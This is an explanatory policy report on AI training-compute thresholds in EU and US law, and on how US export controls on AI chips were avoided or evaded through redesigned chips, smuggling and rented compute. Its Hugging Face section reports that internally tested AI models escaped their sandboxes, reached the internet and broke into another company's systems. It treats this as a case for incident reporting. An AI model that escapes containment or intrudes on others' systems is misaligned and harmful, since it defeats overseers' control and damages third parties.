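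6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

Writing the text takes about two operations per parameter for each token:

2 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^25 FLOP

If the text stays private, the EU total for the student is 2.6 × 10^25, so the Act presumes that the student has systemic risk. Without the compute used to generate the text, the total would be below the threshold. The teacher's own training doesn't count in either case, although the student could not have learned the same things from a weak teacher. The EU total therefore depends on how much text the teacher generated, not on the text's quality. In California, the student's total is well below 10^26 even if the state counts the compute used to generate the text, so the company doesn't have to publish a transparency report when it releases the student.

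In California, training the teacher model makes the company a frontier developer even if it never releases that model. If the company is also over the revenue threshold, its risk summaries for the state must cover its internal use of the teacher. None of these duties requires the company to report on the student model.

The EU's rules are less clear. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the EU market. But the Commission's guidelines treat a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service it provides to others. Generating the training data for a commercial model might count as such a process.

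Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume that models they keep in-house fall outside the Act. The question became urgent after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI reported that a research model available only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. An unreleased teacher model can therefore be dangerous itself, as well as pass on abilities to its student.

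The European Commission's guidelines also treat everything a provider does to a model after its main pre-training run as part of that model's lifecycle, and they mention distillation as one technique that makes it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. A company might therefore have to treat the teacher model and the student model as one. But the annex explicitly excludes the teacher's training compute from the student's total. The annex is more specific, so it is probably the better guide to what counts, though the two passages are hard to reconcile.

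Pistillo and Villalobos would cover any student model whose teacher is above the threshold, released or not. This avoids having to work out how much the student benefited from the teacher's training, which Erben and colleagues consider exceptionally difficult. The rule works best when one company owns both models and knows the teacher's total training compute. A developer that trains on another company's model, or on text from the public internet, may have no way to find out that total. New York's RAISE Act, as first passed by the legislature, took a similar approach. It covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, but later amendments removed that wording.

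### A poor proxy or a first filter?

Some critics think better counting cannot fix compute thresholds. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is too unstable to support a rule. Many improvements make a model more capable without adding to its training total. As Ansari summarises Hooker's position, risk also depends on how people use a model, and more training compute doesn't always mean more risk. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, adds that a threshold rewards providers for getting under it whether or not their models become safer.

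*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, defends thresholds as a first filter, after which regulators should use tests of the models themselves to decide what developers must do. A later study that Heim co-wrote with Erben argues that the EU's threshold doesn't need to be perfect because the Commission can also classify models below it as posing a systemic risk. The study recommends raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, since the lower figure would cover too many older models that probably pose no such risk.

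Heim and Koessler agree with critics that compute is an imperfect measure of risk, and their defence of it as a filter depends on someone being able to correct the filter's mistakes. In the EU, a provider can contest its model's classification, but it has to prove its case, its duties continue while the Commission decides, and its safety measures aren't grounds for exemption. It is harder to correct the classification of a capable model below the threshold, because the Commission has to notice the model and act, and nobody has to notify the Commission about such a model.

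California's law has neither correction. A developer can't ask for an exemption because its frontier model is unremarkable, and no official can add a model trained with less than 10^26 operations, however capable it is. The threshold alone determines which models the law covers, so Hooker's objection applies much more strongly there than in the EU.

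## Are powerful models falling below the thresholds?

Some powerful models are below the American thresholds. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, announced that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. They included models that had advanced the state of the art. Many used "considerably less", according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong about the announcement.

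McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated Claude's training compute, and that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms as well as more compute. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), McCandlish also warned that regulators can miss capable models if they rely only on a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs.

California's law does not treat those models as frontier models, so Anthropic can release them without transparency reports and does not have to report safety incidents that involve only them. Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer, since "most" is consistent with several models being above the threshold. The EU's lower threshold also covers some of these models. McCandlish expects a threshold of 10^25, which Anthropic now proposes, to cover more Claude models, so at least some of them must lie between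 10^25 and 10^26.

McCandlish gave no total for any model and did not name the ones below the threshold. A follow-up post clarified that the figure includes training after pre-training, which California also counts. It is still unclear whether the figure includes the compute larger models used to write training data for smaller ones, which the EU would count if the data stayed private.

It is also unclear how Anthropic counts successive versions of a model. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong writer who publishes estimates of training compute, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI probably keep pre-training the same model and release versions of it along the way. If so, an early version could be below 10^26 and a later one above it.

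### How far off the outside estimates were

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders estimate it from clues such as chip counts and prices. Before the announcement, Nesov guessed in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* that Anthropic's Mythos 5, and possibly OpenAI's GPT-5.5, took about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP to train. Nesov guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Opus 4, a smaller line of Claude models.

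After the announcement, Nesov revised the Opus guess. He halved the computing power, from the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 25,000, and assumed that Anthropic trained with 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones. An H100 performs about half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so this halves the total again. Together, the changes lower the guess to about 7.5 × 10^25, which moves the models from three times the American threshold to three-quarters of it.

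California counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit operation. So someone who knew exactly how many chips a developer used and for how long, but not at which precision, could still be wrong about the legal total by a factor of two.

Some leading models could still be large despite the announcement. Nesov thinks it is consistent with higher compute totals for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, and now uses a working estimate of about 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5.0. These are one person's guesses, and the guess for Opus was wrong by enough to put models on the wrong side of the threshold.

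### How fast a fixed threshold loses coverage

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by the same factor every year, then:

years until the ability is below the threshold = log(compute needed now ÷ threshold) ÷ log(yearly factor)

If an ability takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP today and the compute needed falls threefold each year, it will take 10^26 FLOP a year from now. After that, a developer can reach it without crossing the American threshold. This table shows how long this takes for other starting points and rates.

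| Compute needed today | Falls 2.5-fold a year | Falls 3-fold a year | Falls 10-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | 5 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 3 × 10^26 | 14 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 10^27 | 30 months | 25 months | 12 months |

The 2.5-fold rate matches the older finding that better algorithms effectively double the compute budget every nine months. The threefold rate is close to Nesov's guess about Anthropic's newest training methods. That guess draws on figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which the company published on the day of McCandlish's announcement. The figures track pre-training loss, the error a model makes in predicting text before any reinforcement learning. The tenfold rate only illustrates what could happen if, as McCandlish expects, AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms and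 speed it up.

President Biden's executive order set the threshold of 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, a little over three years ago. If the compute needed has fallen since then at even the slowest of these rates, 2.5-fold a year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP then would now take about 6 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold as well.

No single rate is likely to hold for every developer, though. In *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, an online exchange about measuring algorithmic progress, one participant argues that some of the apparent progress may come from better training data. The participant cites Gopher, a Google language model trained on 20 times more books than the models it outperformed. If a company's advantage comes from data that its rivals can't get, the compute it needs falls much more than theirs does. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains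 more efficiently than its competitors, though the company doesn't know their totals.

Growing budgets, though, push training compute up. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Much of that capacity goes to running models, but if the largest training runs grew at the same pace, a developer whose biggest run took 3 × 10^26 FLOP this year would use 7.5 × 10^26 next year. By then, others could match this year's model with 1.2 × 10^26, and a few months later they could do it below the threshold. The law would still cover the newest and largest models, but it would miss new models as capable as the ones it covered a year or two earlier.

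This matters for international agreements as well as reporting duties. Some proposals would let companies share better algorithms openly, on the theory that governments could monitor every cluster of chips large enough to use them dangerously. backslashN argues that the announcement undermines this plan, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and new methods save a factor of three, matching it still takes 10^26, and matching its successors takes more. That is far too much compute for a small group to hide easily, but a developer could train such a model without crossing a threshold set at "more than 10^26".

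### The Hugging Face break-in

In late July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox (an isolated test environment), reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that OpenAI disclosed the incident without any rule requiring it to. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

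*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), says California's SB 53 is meant to give the state evidence about AI risks so that it can write better rules later. When an AI system broke into another company's computers, the state had no right to a report, even though this is the kind of evidence it would want. People have blamed the law's compute threshold, its narrow definition of a reportable incident, and the fact that the models were unreleased.

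The definition probably explains the gap by itself. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which generally has to involve death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. Stolen credentials or a breached database don't qualify by themselves. The one category that requires no actual harm covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Even then, the behaviour has to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. The July escape arguably belonged in this category, but the state said it didn't meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

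The models' unreleased status is a weaker explanation. It explains why there was no transparency report, since that duty begins with a release, but the statute doesn't limit the duty to report incidents to released frontier models. A model partway through training could still fall outside that duty, because the definition refers to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and an unfinished model may not have reached that total.

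McCandlish's explanation was the compute threshold, according to IT之家. That would be sufficient if both models were below 10^26, since SB 53's incident rules apply only to frontier models. The bill might once have covered smaller models too, but late amendments excluded any that didn't meet the compute threshold, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. However, McCandlish works for a competitor and acknowledges that Anthropic doesn't know how much compute other companies use for training. Without OpenAI's figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether the threshold excluded these models.

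On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, a law it had once opposed, to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor the models for serious incidents, including conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That description closely fits the July break-in. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development. Constantin calls OpenAI the first major AI company to seek changes to the law. The request implied that the existing definition of an incident was too narrow. But the extended law would still cover only frontier models, so it would not help if the models were below the compute threshold.

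California published its own review on 18 November. The summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The review recommends wider incident reporting, independent testing at every stage from training onwards, and baseline standards for all AI companies. These changes could close all the suggested gaps, so we can't tell from them which gap kept the law from covering the July incident.

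Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says Governor Newsom should have signed the stricter SB 1047 in 2024. That bill had a broader definition of a safety incident, which might have covered the break-in. But it used a threshold of 10^26 operations, so it would not have covered the break-in either if the models were trained with fewer.

### Has any developer stayed below on purpose?

Threshold drift and deliberate avoidance can both leave a capable model at 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Companies have an incentive to avoid the thresholds. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports that critics worry companies will stay just below 10^26 operations or arrange their business to stay under the $500 million revenue threshold. But neither Brookings nor the reports of McCandlish's announcement identify a developer that has changed a training run to stay below the compute threshold.

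The most direct evidence that companies are avoiding the thresholds would be internal documents, such as an email telling engineers to shrink a training run because of the law. Less direct evidence would be a company shrinking a planned run after a threshold was announced, without a technical or commercial reason. Training compute totals could also cluster just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, with few models just above.

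The evidence on Anthropic doesn't look much like avoidance. A developer that shrank its models only to escape a threshold would stop just below it, perhaps with a small margin for error, to give up as little compute as possible. Many of the Claude models were considerably below the threshold. If Anthropic is already a frontier developer, it also has little to gain in California by keeping one more model below 10^26, since it would have to write its risk framework anyway. And it is asking for a lower threshold, which it expects would affect it more than most of its rivals. That request has little effect on Anthropic unless legislators act on it, so it is weaker evidence than the compute totals would be.

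Anthropic was also training below 10^26 before California had a threshold. In early 2025, months before Newsom signed SB 53, the company told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Mollick's account on his blog. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour and with the efficiency of Llama 3.1 405B, $30 million to $50 million would pay for roughly 2 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Biden's executive order had used the same threshold until January 2025, so it could have influenced the model's size, but it probably didn't, because the model was so far below the threshold.

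Anthropic also told Mollick that its future models would be much bigger. Most of the 2026 models stayed below 10^26 FLOP, but this does not necessarily mean the plan changed. A model of 8 × 10^25 FLOP would be about three or four times as large as that estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's largest models may be well over the threshold. Smaller models are also cheaper to run for every customer, which gives a developer a commercial reason to improve its algorithms.

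In its one known schedule change, Anthropic postponed a large pre-training run until January 2027. Nesov expects that run to use around 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, fifteen times the American threshold, so the delay wouldn't avoid California's law. The delay would also move the run past the date when the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

There is even less evidence about other developers, and a test for bunching just below the threshold would need figures that almost nobody has. In the invented example of a developer facing $10 million of duties, only runs planned within about 5 percent above the threshold were worth shrinking, so detecting that pattern would require compute totals accurate to a few percent. But Nesov's guess for the Opus models changed by a factor of four in a day. An outsider couldn't distinguish a run trimmed to 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP from one always planned at 7 × 10^25, or from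 one that reached 1.3 × 10^26 and went unreported.

Usually, only the developer can now verify that a model is covered by California's law, but the state may eventually make the totals easier to check. When officials review the law's definitions, they must consider, among other things, whether someone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

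## How are export controls on AI chips circumvented?

Export controls on AI chips have produced much clearer cases of circumvention than compute thresholds have. Since October 2022, American rules have required a licence to ship the most powerful AI chips to China, and for most of that time the stated policy was to refuse it. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, redesigned its products to stay outside the limits (avoidance), while smugglers bought restricted chips and lied about where they were going (evasion). Chinese companies also rented chips abroad, which was generally lawful until November 2026.

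### The 2022 test and the A800

In 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes these rules, required a licence to export a chip to China only if the chip met two conditions.

One condition was interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The limit was 600 gigabytes per second, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*. The other condition was a score of at least 4,800 for computing power, on a measure now called total processing performance:

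total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Chips work faster with shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

312 × 16 = 4,992

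The A100 performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same score. When scores differ between number formats, the highest one counts. Its interconnect runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so the chip met both conditions and needed a licence.

Interconnect speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow connections leave the chips waiting. Nvidia only had to get below one of the two limits, so it kept the A100's computing power and slowed the interconnect. The resulting chip for China, the A800, has an interconnect speed of 400 gigabytes per second, according to AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*.

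Nvidia then did the same with the H100, the A100's much faster successor. The Chinese version, the H800, scored about 15,800 for computing power, more than three times the limit, but it was legal to sell because its interconnect was slow enough. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry newsletter, wrote in 2023 that the two Chinese versions performed almost identically to the originals in real AI work, and that hundreds of thousands had gone to China.

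### Performance density and the H20

The Bureau replied in October 2023. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that officials thought the redesigned chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". They removed interconnect speed from the test. A chip for data centres now needed a full licence if it scored 4,800 or more on total processing performance alone. It also needed one if it scored at least 1,600 and had a performance density of at least 5.92, where:

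performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The area includes the chip's logic circuits made with modern manufacturing methods but excludes separate memory. The A100's area is 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.0.

The density threshold stops buyers from getting round a limit on each chip by buying more, smaller chips. If a designer cut an H100 into quarters, each piece would score about 3,950, below 4,800, but its density would still be about 19, so it would still need a licence. Putting several weaker chips on one circuit board doesn't help either, because the score covers the whole board.

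The 2023 rule also created a middle band, where a company selling to China had to apply at least 25 days before shipping but faced a lighter process. A data-centre chip fell into this band if it scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. The machines that print chips can't make a single piece larger than about 860 square millimetres, so any single piece that scores 2,400 has a density of at least about 2.8, well above the 1.6 cutoff. A company that wanted to sell a large one-piece chip in China without applying first therefore had to keep its score below 2,400.

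Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 2,368, 1.3 percent below the ceiling. Its density is about 2.9. Economists look for values this close to a threshold when they study bunching among taxpayers, although here the evidence is one product's specifications.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Interconnect (GB/s) | Performance density | Licence for China, 2022 test | Licence for China, 2023 test |
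| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | 19 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | 19 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The H20 did much less arithmetic than the H100, but it could fetch data from memory faster, and the export-control test didn't include memory speed. When a model generates an answer, the chip spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters, so the H20 was weak for training but fairly good for running finished models. Chinese customers imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted the chip in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Together, those chips could do as much arithmetic as about 220,000 H100s.

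Nvidia designed both the A800 and the H20 to avoid export rules. The A800's buyers lost very little, so the 2022 test hardly limited training. But the 2023 rule forced Nvidia to remove much of the capability the Bureau wanted to keep from China, and the H20 has less than a sixth of an H100's arithmetic performance.

### From a ban to a 25 percent charge

In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20 specifically, without first writing a better general test. The US government lifted the restriction in July. China then limited imports of the chip, so sales did not resume as Nvidia had hoped.

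The United States loosened its policy further with the H200, which matches the H100's processing speed and has more and faster memory. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers and that the US government would collect a 25 percent charge. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect in January. Officials now decide applications for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips case by case instead of presuming refusal.

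The text in the Federal Register requires the chip to be on sale in the United States already. The exporter must certify that US supply is sufficient and that the Chinese orders won't take factory capacity from American customers. The buyer must show adequate security. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, so that an exporter can't ship something more powerful than it declared.

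The H200 scores nearly seven times as high as the H20, whose performance Nvidia had reduced to fit under the old limit. In 2023 CSET gave the H100 as an example of a chip whose licence for China would probably be refused, but exports of its better successor, the H200, can now be approved. The 4,800 threshold still applies, but for chips up to the H200, exceeding it now leads to a review with conditions. The strictest treatment now applies to newer chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

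Officials chose this change, so it is not threshold drift, but it has the same cause. The fixed score that identified the best chips in 2022 no longer did so by 2026.

### Diversion through other countries

Diversion means sending controlled goods to a buyer or country other than the one declared. The largest diversion prosecution so far involves servers from the American company Super Micro Computer (Supermicro). In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw; a manager in its Taiwan office, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang; and a contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun.

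In *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the Department of Justice alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say the company claimed to be the servers' user but was a pass-through for customers in China. At least $510 million of servers allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

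Supermicro audited the buyer in August 2025. According to the indictment, the defendants had thousands of non-working replica servers put on display because the real ones had already left. Prosecutors say some of the replicas later appeared at a warehouse in preparation for a Commerce Department inspection. The indictment charges the three men but not Supermicro, and describes the company's compliance staff as a target of the deception.

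Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Sun's plea is strong evidence that a diversion scheme existed, but it doesn't prove what Liaw and Chang did or confirm the full $2.5 billion.

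In a second case, checks by private companies stopped a sale. In October 2023, three people allegedly ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in the name of a company in Thailand, intending to send them to China. Of these, 600 contained a controlled chip. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes how the supplier noticed during a compliance review that one of the people involved had a company in China. The chip maker then tried to verify the Thai user and couldn't. The sale fell through, as did a 2024 attempt to buy 500 servers. Prosecutors brought charges only in March 2026, and these too are allegations.

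In both cases, a company in a country with looser rules appears on paper as the customer, and the seller has to rely on what that company says about the chips' final user. Enforcing export controls requires tracking each chip after the sale, whereas a law on AI models can usually place its duties directly on the developer.

### How much has reached China?

Court cases cover only the smuggling that someone has discovered. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tried to estimate the total. Its central estimate is that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI compares chips by how many 8-bit operations they can perform per second.

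The estimate combines evidence of diversion and resale. The evidence that chips are diverted from lawful supply chains comes from indictments and press investigations. The evidence of resale comes from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and reporters can find sellers. Every smuggled chip has to be both diverted and passed to a user, so the two kinds of evidence should give roughly the same total.

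Epoch AI listed diversion cases ranging from a college student with six chips to the Supermicro allegations, totalling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro (about 141,000) and Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company (about 111,000), account for almost 90 percent of that. The Megaspeed figure is based on press reports of a gap between the chips the company imported and the chips Nvidia could later find in its data centres.

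Epoch AI then reduced these figures because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. To account for undiscovered smuggling, it considered shares from 10 to 80 percent for how much of the total the known cases make up. Its central guess was 25 percent, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

A rough version of this calculation shows how much depends on that guess. Suppose three-quarters of the alleged Supermicro chips reached China, half of the Megaspeed chips, and all the others. That makes about 191,000. Epoch AI's central assumption is that 80 percent of the reporting is accurate, which lowers the figure to 153,000. Dividing by the share detected gives the total:

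| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total, in H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI estimated diversion at about 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. It used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with each uncertain number drawn at random from its plausible range. The invented version above gives nearly the same range when only the detection rate changes, so most of the uncertainty comes from that rate, which nobody has measured.

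The resale method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI assumed there were 38 to 150 that year, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. For example, 75 sellers with annual sales of 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 a year. The simulation also included chips that never pass through such sellers. It gave a total of about 700,000 chips over the two years, with an even wider range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

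Epoch AI combined the two results by averaging the random draws, giving more weight to the diversion result. Averaging makes the final range narrower than either original, which would be justified if the two methods made unrelated errors. Because they partly rely on the same cases and reporting, the published range is probably too narrow.

Other estimates are close to Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. But the ChinaTalk figure started from the think tank's, and Epoch AI used part of the same model for its resale calculation, so the three estimates are not independent.

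Even at the low end of the range, smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of the computing power China obtained. The share would be roughly a third at 660,000 H100-equivalents and more than half at the high end. These shares are based on a lawful and domestic supply of around 1.2 million H100-equivalents, inferred from the publicly alleged smuggling total, which equals about a quarter of that supply.

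Tightening the rules also seems to have increased smuggling. The Financial Times, cited by Epoch AI, reported that smugglers moved over $1 billion of chips into China in the months when the H20 was restricted. Buyers who could no longer get the H20 legally looked for smuggled chips, often more powerful ones from the Blackwell generation.

### Foreign subsidiaries and rented chips

The 2022 rule restricted shipments to China and Macau, so a Chinese company could buy chips through a subsidiary in a country such as Singapore and use them from China over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that route by requiring a licence for any buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent company was in China or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever the chips were going. CSET notes that this was the first time the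 Bureau had used a buyer's headquarters to prevent circumvention. The rule also extended the controls to 43 more countries.

The 2023 rule still let Chinese customers rent chips in data centres owned by companies from other countries. CSET pointed out this gap within weeks and expected the government to address it the following year, but the government took three years.

Megaspeed's history shows how hard it can be to distinguish a lawful rental business from evasion. McGuire (2026) recounts that history in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, drawing on New York Times reporting. Three weeks after the government tightened the rules in October 2023, a newly created Singapore company took over Megaspeed from a holding company owned by Alice Huang, then one of its executives. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers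 and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. The Chinese technology company Alibaba then committed to become its main customer, and Megaspeed raised billions of dollars to buy chips.

If Megaspeed was a Singapore company that rented chips to Alibaba, it was probably following the rules at the time. If its real owner was Chinese, the purchases needed licences. If chips left its data centres for China, that was smuggling, whoever owned the company. Investigators have not established which is true. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips.

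The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted large rentals of computing power on 19 November 2026. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires companies to get a licence before shipping advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide significant computing power to customers with Chinese headquarters or parent companies. If a data centre starts serving such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence then. Those already serving them have until 17 February 2027 to get one. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts on shopping sites and social media.

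The threshold for "significant" is a combined total processing performance of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s. At the efficiency of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B training run, they would take about 15 months to perform 10^25 FLOP and about 12 years to reach 10^26. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power for research or a small service, but not enough at one site to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

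Any such threshold gives customers a reason to split their work among several data centres. To counter this, the rule aggregates data centres that are networked to work as one. Training a single model across several sites requires good connections between them, so those sites would probably count as linked. The rule may be easier to avoid when running copies of a finished model for different users, since the copies don't need those connections. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether the rule would aggregate them.

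The same rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files the required reports. Morrison Foerster thinks the rule's claims about whether some earlier rental arrangements were lawful could be challenged.

McGuire notes that American law also doesn't stop companies from selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States, because the chips don't cross a border. Megaspeed may have received some of its chips from one such firm, Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker on the government's list of restricted companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended a rule that would have applied the list's restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. The suspension runs for a year, until 9 November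 2026, unless the bureau extends it.

Congress has been slower than the Bureau. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring rented computing power directly under export-control law. McGuire predicted on 5 December that Congress would pass three related measures by the end of the year. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would write the restrictions on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months, so that the administration couldn't relax them as it did for the H200. Another, the MATCH Act, would tighten controls on chipmaking machines.

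### Have the controls worked?

The claim that the controls have failed is strongest for their first year. In September 2023 SemiAnalysis published an article headlined "US Sanctions Have Failed". Chinese companies could then still buy the A800 and H800 and lose very little. The Bureau had argued that even a six-month delay before its 2022 rule took effect would have let Chinese companies stockpile equipment and components. Because of how the rule was worded, they had about a year to stockpile powerful chips anyway. But a month after its article, SemiAnalysis called the revised rules very strong and thought they closed most of the loopholes.

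Critics now have much better evidence of smuggling. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). This was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In his written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them, and said that no company could stop smuggling alone.

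Nvidia has reason to deny smuggling because it earns money from chips whether or not they later reach China, and it faces investigation if it ignored warning signs. Its chief executive's admission that smuggling happens is therefore more credible than the denials that accompanied it. But the testimony contains little evidence of its scale. Senators pressed Huang on how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire describes the answers as evasive.

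Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, also cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Epoch AI's estimate doesn't include rented chips, so China's access to computing power was greater than the smuggling and sales figures suggest.

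But the same figures are the best evidence that the controls have limited China's computing power. Epoch AI says its central estimate of smuggled chips amounts to about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, which implies a world total of around 22 million H100-equivalents. China's lawful, domestic and smuggled supply together would then be about 8 or 9 percent of that total. The chips smuggled into China over two years provided about as much computing power as one American company, xAI, had at the end of 2025.

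The H20 sales also suggest that the controls reduced the computing power Chinese customers could buy. In cases that Epoch AI lists, H100s cost about $25,000 each from the manufacturer, so the $18 billion that Chinese customers spent on H20s would have bought some 720,000 H100s. The H20s they got had the processing power of 220,000 H100s. For training, the controls therefore seem to have cut what the money bought by more than two-thirds. The loss was smaller for companies that mainly wanted to run models, because the H20 has fast memory. Smuggled chips also sold for up to twice the manufacturer's price, which buyers would not have paid if they could have bought what they needed legally.

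Some of China's shortage results from its own policy. China restricted H20 imports after Washington allowed them again, and it may also limit purchases of the H200 because it wants its companies to use domestic chips. Export controls can also speed up the development of those domestic chips, as CSET predicted in 2023. In that case, China would later regain some of the computing power it loses now, from factories that the United States can't regulate as easily.

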